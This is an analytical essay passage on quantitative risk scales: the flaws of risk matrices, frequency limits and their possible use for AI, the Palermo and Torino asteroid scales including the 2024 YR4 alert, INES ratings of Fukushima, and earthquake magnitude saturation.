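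Lewis's group still thought that breaking accidents into chains of failures was a sound way to find weaknesses. The study had correctly identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major sources of risk, and both were important in the Three Mile Island accident. Such estimates are probably more trustworthy for comparing the risks of two designs of the same plant than for comparing a plant's risk with that of a meteorite, because many errors in the method affect both designs equally.

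### How a risk matrix can reverse a ranking

Many organisations avoid precise frequencies by using a risk matrix, a grid with bands of frequency on one axis and bands of severity on the other. Each cell has a rating such as "low", "medium" or "high". In 2008, the risk analyst Anthony Cox proved that such a grid can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) gives a geometric explanation. If risk is frequency times severity, hazards with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve. The cells have horizontal and vertical edges that can't follow this curve, so some points in a higher-rated cell have less risk than some points in a lower-rated one.

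A matrix might score frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and divide each scale at 0.5. It would rate a hazard as low if both scores are below 0.5, medium if only one is above, and high if both are above.

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 | Low |
| B | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

Hazard A has four times the risk of hazard B, but the matrix gives B priority. The problem is worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Both hazards in the table fit the formula frequency = 0.75 − severity. Among hazards that fit it, every one rated low has a risk above 0.125, and every one rated medium has a risk below that. For these hazards, the matrix therefore gets every comparison between low and medium wrong, which is worse than choosing at random.

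Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells a practical case from Cox that uses an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks fall in the top frequency band. The standard rates the severity of a one-ounce leak as negligible, which makes the overall risk medium, and the severity of a 10-pound leak as at least marginal, which makes the overall risk high. But the small leaks add up to 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, more than five times as much as the large one. Ten pounds at once could still do more damage if the soil can absorb an ounce at a time, but the people filling in the matrix would not have considered this. A matrix could similarly underrate the risk from a chatbot that does a little harm in each of millions of conversations.

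It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, as in Cox's worst case, yet the matrix ranked them correctly. It reversed a ranking only when the researchers added invented hazards that fitted the same pattern. But the matrix was very coarse, giving the same low rating to infections whose risks differed by a factor of 1,000. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices as an aid to discussion, while Krisper would replace them with numerical ranges. Krisper's advice seems better for setting a legal threshold, since a company could escape a duty by shifting a hazard into a neighbouring cell of the matrix.

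Cox also set out conditions for a consistent matrix. Every top-rated hazard must be riskier than every bottom-rated one, ratings must not jump from lowest to highest without passing through the middle, and equal risks must get equal ratings as far as the grid allows. A three-colour matrix with three or four bands on each axis can meet these conditions in only one way, which gives the lowest rating to everything in the lowest frequency band, however severe. This is logical if the band extends down to zero and severity has a maximum. But it would sort AI risks badly, because the worst outcomes that people worry about would fall in that band and get the same rating as trivial ones. A matrix also rates each hazard separately, as TU Delft notes, whereas an F-N curve adds them together, so a company with 50 hazards could have an unacceptable total risk even if the matrix rated each one acceptable.

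### What a frequency limit for AI would need

A legislature could derive a limit for AI in the way the British authorities derived theirs for aircraft. Suppose it starts with accidents and attacks that kill more than 50 people in the United States, which happen about 0.4 times a year, and decides that frontier AI may add no more than a tenth to that rate. Suppose also that there are ten developers, and that each has ten separate routes by which its models could cause such an event, such as helping to make a pathogen or attacking a power grid. The limit for each route would be

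0.4 × 0.1 / (10 × 10) = 0.0004 a year

or once in 2,500 years. Everything after the 0.4 is a choice or a guess. The British authorities could estimate the share of crashes that aircraft systems caused, but AI has no record of mass-casualty events from which to take a share. If ten more developers entered the market, the legislature would have to halve everyone's limit or accept twice the total.

A limit also needs a unit of exposure. Aviation uses the flight hour, and an AI limit could use a year, a conversation or an hour of an agent's work. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a fatal technical fault. With 1,000 such cars, the fault would kill someone about once a century, but with 10 million it would kill 100 people a year, although each driver's risk would be the same. A limit per conversation would let the total harm from a popular chatbot grow in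 the same way. For events that could kill many people at once, a yearly limit on each developer makes more sense, because it requires a system to become safer per use as more people use it.

The hardest part is showing that a developer meets the limit. Experience alone can't do it. To be 95% confident that an event happens less than once in 2,500 years, an observer would need about 7,500 years without one. Engineers deal with this by multiplying the frequencies of smaller failures that they can measure. A developer might reason that one capable group a year will try to misuse its model for a mass attack, that its safeguards fail in 1 attempt out of 100, and that 1 in 25 of the groups that get help will succeed:

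1 × 1/100 × 1/25 = 1/2,500

This only just meets the limit, and it treats an attacker like a faulty valve, even though an attacker can try again with a different approach. If the group can make 50 independent attempts, the chance that the safeguards fail at least once is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%, and the frequency rises to about once in 64 years. Wisakanto and colleagues also point out that engineers can estimate a power grid's reliability from the known failure rates of its generators and transformers, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. They compare the task to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself".

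Under their 2025 framework, assessors deal with this by giving broad bands of probability and severity, each perhaps a factor of ten wide, along with the evidence and assumptions behind them. The framework then combines the bands into overall estimates for an AI system. These estimates can be compared with a limit, but the framework leaves the decision-maker to set that limit. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice requires developers to state which risks they will accept, but they can define those risks by what a model can do, without giving a frequency. In the same year, the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the probability that a highly advanced system would escape human control, which would also produce an estimate rather than a limit.

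Broad bands reflect the uncertainty, but they make a limit much harder to apply. If each of the three factors in the example could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true frequency could be anywhere from once in 93 years to once in 67,500 years. A regulator could not use such a range to decide whether the developer is just inside the limit. The regulator could still identify a developer whose whole range is above the limit, or one that has no estimate.

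The more practical benefit may come after a model's release, because each factor in the calculation is a prediction people can check. If a developer assumes its safeguards fail in 1 attempt out of 100, but monitoring shows they fail in 1 out of 10, its estimate is ten times too low, and a regulator should hear about it before anyone is hurt. One mass-casualty event in the first three years would be even stronger evidence, because a system that met the limit would have only about a 0.1% chance of causing one by that route in that time.

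## Asteroid scales that compare a threat with the background risk

The limits for reactors, chemical plants and aircraft apply to whole classes of accident, but astronomers more often have to judge a single threat. They have found an asteroid, calculated the chance that it will hit Earth on a certain date, and need to decide how much attention it deserves. Other asteroids also hit Earth, so astronomers divide that chance by the background risk, which is the chance that any asteroid of similar or greater energy will hit before that date.

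### The Palermo scale

Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, proposed the scale that specialists now use. A reading on the Palermo scale is

PS = log10(P / (f × T))

P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it might happen, and f is the background frequency, the average number of impacts a year with at least as much energy. For an energy of E megatons of TNT,

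f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

The background frequency f is the expected number of impacts per year at or above a given energy. It follows a power law, like the exceedance curves for ordinary disasters. The curve gives one impact of at least 1 megaton every 33 years and one of at least 100 megatons about every 1,300 years. Multiplying f by T, the number of years until the date in question, gives the expected number of such impacts before then.

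A reading of 0 on the Palermo scale means the threat equals the background. Each whole step is a factor of ten, so a threat at +1 is ten times the background and a threat at −2 is 1% of it. According to *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, a guide from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, threats below −2 have no likely consequences, those from −2 to 0 merit careful monitoring, and those above 0 generally merit some concern.

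The scale measures how unusual a threat is, which can differ greatly from how bad it is. Chesley and colleagues tested it on Eros, a huge asteroid with about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting Earth roughly a million years from now. Its expected impact energy (probability times energy) is 160 megatons, far more than for any other threat they examined in detail. But it rates only −3.9 on the scale, because the chance that some other asteroid will hit with as much energy as Eros would in the same period is about 8,000 times as high. They therefore recommended calculating both the expected energy and the scale value.

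### The alert over 2024 YR4

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. According to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025), three centres, at NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the Italian service NEODyS, first put the chance of an impact on December 22, 2032 at about 0.05%. The estimate passed 1% in late January and, by NASA's calculation, peaked at 3.1% on February 18.

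Astronomers thought the asteroid was about 56 metres across and would arrive at 17 kilometres per second. At a typical density, that gives an energy of about 8 megatons. With 7.84 years to go, the reading at the peak was:

- f = 0.03 × 8^(−0.8) ≈ 0.0057 a year, or one impact every 176 years
- f × T = 0.0057 × 7.84 ≈ 0.045
- PS = log10(0.031 / 0.045) ≈ −0.16

ESA estimated a slightly lower probability, 2.8%, and its *Newsletter March 2025* (2025) gives the peak value as −0.20. By this formula, the most alarming asteroid in two decades was slightly less threatening than the background risk, and ESA called the case "not so unusual".

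The probability rose for weeks because better observations narrowed the range of the asteroid's possible positions while Earth remained within it. Suppose those positions were spread evenly along a line 1.3 million kilometres long that passed through Earth. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it would cover 1% of the line. If better observations cut the line to 410,000 kilometres and Earth was still on it, Earth would cover 3.1%. The probability keeps rising until the line no longer reaches Earth, and then it falls sharply.

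Observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the impact probability on February 19, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. The probability was below 1% by February 20. On February 24, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) announced that it had dropped to 0.004%, or about −3 on the Palermo scale.

Apophis, the asteroid behind the previous great alert, had a similar peak impact probability of 2.7% in December 2004. But its Palermo reading was +1.07, about 12 times the background risk, because it is more than 300 metres across. The formula puts impacts of that energy at roughly one every 10,000 years, so the background risk over the 24 years until the possible impact in 2029 was only about 0.2%. The alert lasted only a few days. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026)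 recounts how astronomers ruled out the impact after finding images of Apophis taken three months before its discovery.

The 2024 YR4 case is a good example of matching the threshold to the burden of the duty. A Palermo value above −2 triggered only the lightest duty, which was for the three centres to check one another's calculations before publishing. The heavier duties depended on probability and size. IAWN has to warn the world about any asteroid larger than 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of impact, and it did so in January 2025 for the first time outside an exercise. 2024 YR4 also met the space agencies' planning guidelines for starting work on a mission to deflect an asteroid. The planning group chose to wait until about the end of April, when the asteroid would fade from view, because the delay would do little harm and the threat would probably disappear.

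### A separate scale for the public

The public heard about 2024 YR4 mostly through the Torino scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with its energy. Level 3, which 2024 YR4 reached, means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause localised destruction. Levels 8 to 10 apply only to collisions that are certain to happen.

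Chesley and colleagues thought the Torino scale suited the public but not specialists. Nearly every asteroid is at level 0, so the scale can't help astronomers decide which to observe first. It also gives the same level to a possible impact in 90 days and one in 90 years. Chesley and colleagues designed the Palermo scale for communication among astronomers and wrote that it was "not intended for public communication".

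The two scales can rank threats very differently, as the five highest Palermo readings in ESA's newsletter show:

| Asteroid | Palermo reading | Torino level | Possible impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apophis | +1.07 | 4 | 2029 |
| 2002 NT7 | +0.18 | 1 | 2019 |
| 1950 DA | +0.17 | None (more than 100 years away) | 2880 |
| 2024 YR4 | −0.20 | 3 | 2032 |
| 2004 VD17 | −0.23 | 2 | 2102 |

2002 NT7 was a far larger asteroid than 2024 YR4 and had a far smaller chance of impact. The threat it posed was more unusual relative to the background risk, but it rated two levels lower on the Torino scale.

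Richard Binzel, the MIT astronomer who created the Torino scale, revised its wording but not its calculations after critics said it was scaring people. MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* reported in April 2005 that the description of levels 2 to 4 had changed from "meriting concern" to meriting "attention by astronomers". The new text also emphasised that further observations would almost always bring the level down to 0.

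2024 YR4 still made the news after the revision, as it should have. Under the current wording, which NASA publishes, a level 3 object merits attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than a decade away. Borzych counted more than 75 news reports in about four weeks and judged most of them accurate, though one newspaper redrew a map of possible impact sites to add countries. Borzych's review for NASA is not a neutral assessment of the agency's publicity, but nothing in this record suggests a panic.

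The BS Detector's blog post *Scaling Surprise in the Southern Skies* points out that the Torino scale puts a 5-kilometre asteroid with a 98% chance of impact at level 7, but a 25-metre one with a 99% chance at level 8. World Wide Words' *Palermo scale* says that the Palermo scale gives newspapers "yet another incomprehensible number", and that a negative value seems to imply a less than zero chance of impact. Benny Peiser, a researcher quoted in *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, argued that both scales flag asteroids before the data are reliable. Sparse data already affect the impact probability, because they widen the range of possible paths. But neither scale shows the public how quickly a reading is likely to change, and Borzych found that journalists often asked why the number kept changing.

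### How much depends on the background rate

The claim that 2024 YR4 was no more threatening than the background depends on the formula for f, which is more than twenty years old. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, a presentation by the JPL analyst who tracked the asteroid, puts the average interval between impacts of this size at about 5,000 years. D'Abramo (2010), in *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*, uses a formula based on diameter that gives about 800 years for a 56-metre asteroid. The peak reading changes accordingly:

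| Source of the background rate | Average interval | Reading at 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Palermo formula | 176 years | −0.2 |
| D'Abramo's formula | About 800 years | +0.5 |
| Farnocchia | About 5,000 years | +1.3 |

By Farnocchia's figure, the asteroid was 20 times as threatening as the background risk and deserved the attention it received. Its size was also uncertain, with early estimates from 40 to 90 metres, and that range alone would move the Palermo reading from about −0.5 to +0.3.

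Estimates also differ for other sizes. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) lists eight estimates for asteroids larger than 140 metres. They range from one impact in 100,000 years to one in 2,000, though most are much closer together. For asteroids larger than 10 metres, *NEOMOD 3* (2024) gives an impact rate about four times lower than one based on observed fireballs.

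The Palermo scale still works for its main purpose. Astronomers all use the same formula, so an error in f shifts the readings of similar-sized asteroids by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The scale is much less reliable for telling the public that a threat is below the background risk.

D'Abramo also questions the impact probability, P. Monitoring systems flag hundreds of asteroids a year, and nearly all turn out to be harmless. He divided the number of real impacts by the number of flagged asteroids and estimated that a flagged asteroid the size of Apophis had less than a one-in-a-million chance of hitting Earth. But this treats Apophis as a typical flagged asteroid, when its 2.7% probability already made it exceptional. That Apophis and 2024 YR4 both missed is little evidence that their probabilities were too high, because two misses had a 94% chance (0.973 × 0.969) if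 those probabilities were correct.

Farnocchia's presentation contains a better check. If impacts of a certain size happen every 5,000 years and alerts giving a 1% chance of impact are accurate, one alert in 100 should end in an impact, so alerts should come about every 50 years. This assumes that astronomers spot every such asteroid years ahead, which they can't yet do. With complete surveys, much more frequent alerts would mean the calculated probabilities were too high.

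### What AI has and what it lacks

An AI version of the Palermo scale would need an agreed background frequency for each size of harm and a defensible probability for the threat. Few kinds of AI harm have both:

| Kind of harm | Background frequency | Probability of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes of self-driving cars | Good, from human drivers' crashes per mile | Good for single crashes, poor for a fault across a whole fleet |
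| Suicide among chatbot users | Good, from national death records | Poor, since nobody has established how much a chatbot changes the risk |
| Large frauds and cyberattacks | Partial, since victims don't report every loss | Partial, since tests measure what a model can do but not how often criminals will succeed |
| Attacks with biological or chemical weapons | Poor, from a handful of cases | Poor, mostly from expert judgement |
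| Models acting outside human control | Almost none before 2026 | None for catastrophes |

A ratio like the Palermo scale's, which compares the forecast probability of an event with the background risk, would be most valuable for rare catastrophes, but the two numbers are least reliable for those harms. Where both are reliable, harm is common enough for a regulator to compare observed counts with expected ones, so a forecast adds little.

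For models acting outside human control, f is close to zero, so even a tiny P would produce a very high reading. A regulator could avoid this by comparing the threat with harm of the same size from other causes, but would then have to choose which causes. Astronomers mostly avoid that choice because they compare asteroids with other asteroids. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance that its model will contribute to an event that kills more than 50 people in the United States within two years. Compared with all such events, storms included (2.1 a year by the earlier count), the reading is −2.6. Compared with accidents and attacks alone (0.4 a year), it is −1.9. Compared with biological and chemical attacks alone, which we guess happen on that scale once every 100 years, it is −0.3. Under JPL's guide, the first reading indicates an event with no likely consequences, and the other two indicate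 one that merits careful monitoring.

The probability is even harder to defend. An asteroid's path follows well-understood physics, and observatories share their measurements. The three centres' first estimates for 2024 YR4 were within 20% of one another, and at the peak they ranged from 2.3% to 3.1%. The survey and the forecasting tournaments described earlier gave estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe that differed by a factor of at least 28, partly because they defined catastrophe differently. AI companies also keep much of the evidence private. With better observations, astronomers can determine years in advance whether an asteroid will hit, but no test of a model can yet establish whether someone will use it in an attack.

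Large cyberattacks are probably the best candidate for a trial. If evaluators put the chance that a new model would cause a billion-dollar attack or theft within a year at 5%, the reading would be log10(0.05 / 0.44), or about −0.9, using the earlier rate of 0.44 a year. If their estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true value could be anywhere from −1.9 to just above 0. That range is too wide to justify halting a model, but it would justify a second opinion from an independent group with the same data, as a reading above −2 does for asteroids. The evaluators should also publish P, f and T separately, so that outsiders can tell whether a lower reading means a smaller threat or only a different choice of background.

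## Scales of size alone: nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes

The Palermo scale compares a threat with the harm that nature does anyway. The better-known scales for nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes rate each event by its size alone. This makes them simpler, but decades of use have exposed several problems with such scales.

### The nuclear event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) dates from 1990. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, developed it with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. It has seven levels above zero, and its designers wanted each to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The examples here come mostly from IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, a leaflet for the public, and the release figures from IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological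 Event Scale User's Manual* (2009):

| Level | Example | Release (terabecquerels of iodine-131) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Below scale | No safety significance | None specified |
| 1 Anomaly | Theft of an industrial gauge with a weak radioactive source | None specified |
| 2 Incident | Failure in the emergency power supply at Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 | None specified |
| 3 Serious incident | Fire that disabled safety systems at Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 | None specified |
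| 4 Accident with local consequences | Fatal overexposure of workers at Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 | Tens to 500 |
| 5 Accident with wider consequences | Damage to the reactor core at Three Mile Island, 1979 | 500 to 5,000 |
| 6 Serious accident | Explosion of a waste tank at Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 | 5,000 to 50,000 |
| 7 Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 | Over 50,000 |

A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays a second. Some substances are more dangerous than others, so raters convert each release to the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. One terabecquerel of caesium-137 counts as 40 terabecquerels of iodine-131, and one of plutonium-239 counts as 10,000. Noble gases such as xenon count as practically zero.

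Raters assess an event against three criteria and assign the highest resulting level. One criterion is the effect on people and the environment. At the lower levels this depends on the doses people received, but for accidents it depends mainly on the amount of radioactive material released, because the IAEA reasons that a quick evacuation can keep doses small even in a bad accident. Deaths from radiation also count. One death means at least level 4, more than three mean level 5, and more than 30 mean level 6. Deaths alone can't raise the level above 6, so 31 deaths and 31,000 would get the same level unless the release was large enough for level 7.

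Another criterion covers damage to the barriers inside a large nuclear plant. This is why Three Mile Island is at level 5, although most of its radioactive material stayed in the building.

The remaining criterion, "defence in depth", lets raters grade an event that harmed nobody. Nuclear plants have several layers of protection, such as backup generators and spare cooling pumps. Raters consider how many layers failed, how many were left, and how bad the accident could have been if those had failed too. They can add a level if several failures shared a cause or the staff had a poor attitude to safety. Most nuclear events are faults with no consequences, and the IAEA points out that a scale of actual harm would put all of them at zero.

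A near miss can be rated no higher than level 3 under this criterion, and the limit is lower for equipment that could never cause a large accident. An event in which only one valve prevented a reactor meltdown therefore ranks below an accident that killed one worker. This ranking suits a scale for the public, who expect harm when they hear the word "accident", but it is less suited to engineers, who may learn more from the near miss.

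INES also has a strict causal condition. If a worker at a nuclear plant dies from a fall or an electric shock, the death isn't rated on the scale, because radiation played no part in it. The scale therefore doesn't need a high threshold to exclude ordinary industrial accidents. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks either.

### How Fukushima reached level 7

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactor cores melted. *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (Merrifield, 2011) recounts that a Japanese agency put the first damaged reactor at INES level 4 on March 13. The next day, France's nuclear regulator argued for level 5 or 6. On March 18, the Japanese authorities rated the three reactors as separate accidents, each at level 5.

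The final step came on April 12. According to IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011), Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, combined the three reactors into one event and gave it a provisional level 7. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* reports the estimates behind this decision, which were 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137. In iodine-131 equivalent, that is

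130,000 + (40 × 6,100) = 374,000 terabecquerels

or more than seven times the boundary for level 7.

The new estimate of the release raised the rating to level 7, and combining the reactors made little difference. The three reactors released an estimated 374,000 terabecquerels in total, so at least one of them must have released at least a third of that, or about 125,000, and would have reached level 7 by itself.

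Another official Japanese estimate was higher, at 630,000 terabecquerels. *A disastrous piece of risk communication?*, a blog post by Understanding Uncertainty, a Cambridge University statistics programme, puts Chernobyl's release at 5.2 million terabecquerels. Fukushima had therefore released between 7% and 12% as much as Chernobyl, and NISA put it at about 10%. The two accidents still had the same rating because the scale has no level 8.

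They also affected people nearby very differently. Ross (2011), in *Fukushima and Chernobyl*, quotes Robert Peter Gale, who led a medical team at Chernobyl. Gale attributed 6,000 thyroid cancer cases to that accident. For Fukushima, he expected few thyroid cancers, and 200 to 1,500 extra cancers of all kinds over fifty years, if the situation got no worse.

The upgrade was late as well as coarse. The most serious release into the air happened around March 15, four weeks before the rating reached 7. Merrifield, a former American nuclear regulator who by then worked in the industry, thought a higher rating should have come a week or two sooner. The delay made people think the accident was getting worse when the reactors were becoming more stable. He also suggested that level 7 might be too high, but the rating was correct by the manual's boundaries, so his objection is to the scale itself.

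The IAEA's public description made the problem worse by saying that a level 7 accident has "widespread health and environmental effects", when raters can assign that level from the amount of radioactive material released alone. Understanding Uncertainty criticised the Japanese government for announcing a figure in terabecquerels without mentioning health, although under the IAEA's guidance, announcements should describe the effects on people.

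### Smythe's alternative

David Smythe, a British geophysicist, designed a replacement for INES that summer. In *Nuclear accidents*, he objects that no accident can exceed level 7, however large. He regards INES as an exercise in public relations, and notes that the IAEA's document never uses the words "catastrophe" or "disaster". He also distinguishes an accident's magnitude (how much radioactivity escaped) from its effects on people. INES combines the two in one number.

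Level 5 is an example of this last problem. It includes Three Mile Island, where the main damage was inside the plant. It also includes the Windscale fire of 1957 in England, which released up to 2,300 terabecquerels, and a 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, where scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source and four people died. Someone who knows only that an accident was level 5 can't tell which of these it resembled.

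Smythe's Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale uses a single formula:

M = log10(20R)

R is the release into the air outside the plant, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. The factor of 20 lines the scale up with INES, so that releases of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 terabecquerels have magnitudes of exactly 4, 5 and 6. For Chernobyl,

M = log10(20 × 5,200,000) = log10(104,000,000) ≈ 8.0

Fukushima's magnitude depends on which estimate of the release we use. The last two estimates here appear in Smythe (2011), in *Appendix*:

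| Accident and estimate | Release (terabecquerels) | M |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, April 2011, lower | 374,000 | 6.9 |
| Fukushima, April 2011, higher | 630,000 | 7.1 |
| Fukushima, June 2011 | 770,000 | 7.2 |
| Fukushima, October 2011 | 1,592,000 | 7.5 |
| Chernobyl | 5,200,000 | 8.0 |

If INES had continued upwards in tenfold steps, level 8 would begin at magnitude 7 and level 9 at magnitude 8. Chernobyl would just reach level 9, and Fukushima would be at level 7 or 8. Without a top level, INES would therefore have rated Chernobyl above Fukushima, even with the uncertainty about Fukushima.

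Smythe's scale leaves out releases into water. It also measures only the size of a release, so it can give a low score to an accident that killed people. The accident at Tokaimura killed two workers, but Smythe estimates that it released only about 2 terabecquerels of iodine, a magnitude of 1.6.

Smythe's figure for Three Mile Island is harder to defend. He assumes that 100 million curies (3.7 million terabecquerels) escaped, ten times the official figure he cites, which gives the accident a magnitude of 7.9, almost equal to Chernobyl's. He acknowledges that the number is contentious, and supports it with disputed studies of cancer near the plant. But official investigators found that nearly all the escaped radioactivity was in noble gases, which count for practically nothing under the IAEA conversion method that Smythe says he uses. They estimated that about 15 curies (0.6 terabecquerels)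 of iodine escaped, which gives a magnitude of about 1.

Other researchers have relied on his magnitudes. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, found that the four largest releases, including Three Mile Island, were far bigger than the trend among smaller ones would predict, and suggested that accidents can run out of control past a certain size. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) points out that Fukushima did sixty times as much damage as Three Mile Island with a smaller release. Release is a poor guide to damage, but Tokaimura is better evidence of this than the comparison between Fukushima and Three Mile Island.

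Wheatley and colleagues also compared INES with the cost of accidents, counting each death as $6 million. They collected 174 accidents, of which 72 had an INES level. On average, the cost rose by a factor of only 2.7 from one level to the next, and accidents at levels 3 and 4 cost about the same. Fukushima cost so much that it would have to be rated 10.6 to fit the trend. INES isn't presented as a measure of cost, so this doesn't prove the ratings wrong, but the level isn't a reliable way to estimate an accident's cost.

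### What the IAEA says its scale is for

The IAEA agrees that INES is a communication tool. Its manual says that the scale should not determine which events operators must report or how emergency services respond. It also says that people should not use the scale to compare the safety of countries or companies, because there are too few events at level 2 and above and countries report minor events differently. Raters should issue a provisional level quickly and correct it later. INES serves as something like a threshold only in voluntary reporting, where the IAEA encourages countries to share any event at level 2 or above, within 24 hours if possible.

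This is a good answer to critics who want INES to be a scientific instrument, but it does not address the scale's failure as a communication tool in April 2011. The IAEA responded slowly. In April 2018, experts from 51 countries met to review a draft manual that drew on the experience of 2011 (IAEA, 2018).

Smythe's scale might not be any easier to understand. Few people who saw magnitudes of 7.1 and 8.0 would realise that the second release was eight times as large as the first. *The RAIN scale* (American Nuclear Society, 2025) also objects to a newer radiation scale modelled on INES, on the grounds that the public can't readily interpret logarithmic scales. Saying that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much as Chernobyl would have been clearer than either number.

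### Magnitude and intensity in earthquakes

Smythe criticizes INES for mixing magnitude and intensity, which seismologists have long kept separate. An earthquake has one magnitude, which measures its size at the source, and many intensities, which measure how strongly the ground shook in each place. The Mercalli intensity scale runs from I, for shaking that people don't feel, to XII, for total destruction.

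An earthquake can have a high magnitude but a low intensity at the surface. In 2013, a magnitude 8.3 earthquake under the Sea of Okhotsk, off Russia's Pacific coast, released about 90 times as much energy as the magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti in 2010. The Okhotsk earthquake killed nobody because it was about 600 kilometres underground. The Haitian earthquake was shallow and close to a crowded capital, and it killed more than 100,000 people. Rescuers need a map of intensity, but tsunami forecasters need the magnitude.

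### When the readings stop rising

Charles Richter's original 1935 magnitude scale was based on the height of the trace that an earthquake left on a particular kind of seismograph. This worked well for moderate earthquakes in California. But a very large earthquake breaks a longer stretch of fault over a longer time, and much of its extra energy goes into slow waves. An instrument tuned to faster waves barely registers the increase, so its readings level off, an effect seismologists call saturation.

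Richter's scale saturates at about magnitude 7. A later scale, based on slower waves, saturated a little above 8. It put both the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and the Chilean earthquake of 1960 at about 8.3, although the Chilean one released about 250 times as much energy. INES saturates too, but only because its designers made 7 the top level, and anyone can look up the size of a radioactive release to see how far it exceeded the boundary for level 7. When an instrument saturates, the reading looks normal and the missing information may not exist anywhere else.

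Thomas Hanks and Hiroo Kanamori solved the problem in 1979 with the moment magnitude scale, which measures the movement of the fault itself. The seismic moment, M₀, is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of fault that slipped and the average distance it moved. The magnitude is then

Mw = (2/3) × (log10(M₀) − 9.1)

with M₀ in newton-metres. For the Japanese earthquake of 2011, rough figures are a stiffness of 4 × 10¹⁰ pascals, an area of 400 by 200 kilometres and an average slip of 12 metres:

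- M₀ = (4 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10¹⁰) × 12 ≈ 3.8 × 10²²
- Mw = (2/3) × (22.6 − 9.1) = 9.0

A larger area or a longer slip always gives a higher number, so the scale doesn't saturate. Each whole step up means about 32 times as much energy.

Moment magnitude takes longer to calculate, however, and the March 2011 earthquake in Japan delayed it further by sending most of the country's suitable seismometers off their scales. The Japan Meteorological Agency aimed to warn the coast within about three minutes, so it used a faster method, which saturated and gave 7.9, implying about one forty-fifth of the true energy. The agency therefore forecast a tsunami of 6 metres in Miyagi prefecture and 3 metres in Iwate and Fukushima. Some residents reportedly stayed where they were because their sea walls were higher than that. The agency raised its forecast 28 minutes after the earthquake, to at least 10 metres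 in Miyagi and 6 metres in the other two, but power cuts kept many people from hearing the new warning. The water reached more than 10 metres above sea level along hundreds of kilometres of coast, and more than 18,000 people died or went missing.

The agency changed its procedure in 2013. If it suspects that an earthquake is too large for the fast method, it now bases its first warning on the largest earthquake thought possible in the area. It also describes the expected wave as "huge" instead of giving a height. This will cause some needless evacuations, but a miss here does far more harm than a false alarm.

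### How often each magnitude occurs

Magnitude has another advantage over INES levels, which is that seismologists know roughly how often each one occurs. In the 1940s, Beno Gutenberg and Richter found that

log10(N) = a − bM

where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more. The constant *a* depends on how active the region is, and *b* is usually close to 1, so each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. The world has about 150 earthquakes a year of magnitude 6 or more. The law therefore predicts 15 of magnitude 7 or more and 1.5 of magnitude 8 or more, and the actual averages are about 16 and 1.

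The frequency of earthquakes by magnitude follows an exceedance curve like the ones for disasters. An increase of one magnitude means 32 times the energy but only a tenth as many earthquakes, so the exponent for energy is log10(10)/log10(32), or about 0.67. Because energy rises faster than frequency falls, the largest earthquakes account for most of the energy.

The law is less reliable for the largest earthquakes. It predicts one of magnitude 9 or more about every seven years, but there have been only five since 1900, or about one every 25 years. Few faults are long enough to produce one. Extrapolating from small events to catastrophes, for AI or anything else, could likewise give an estimate that is too high, or one that is too low.

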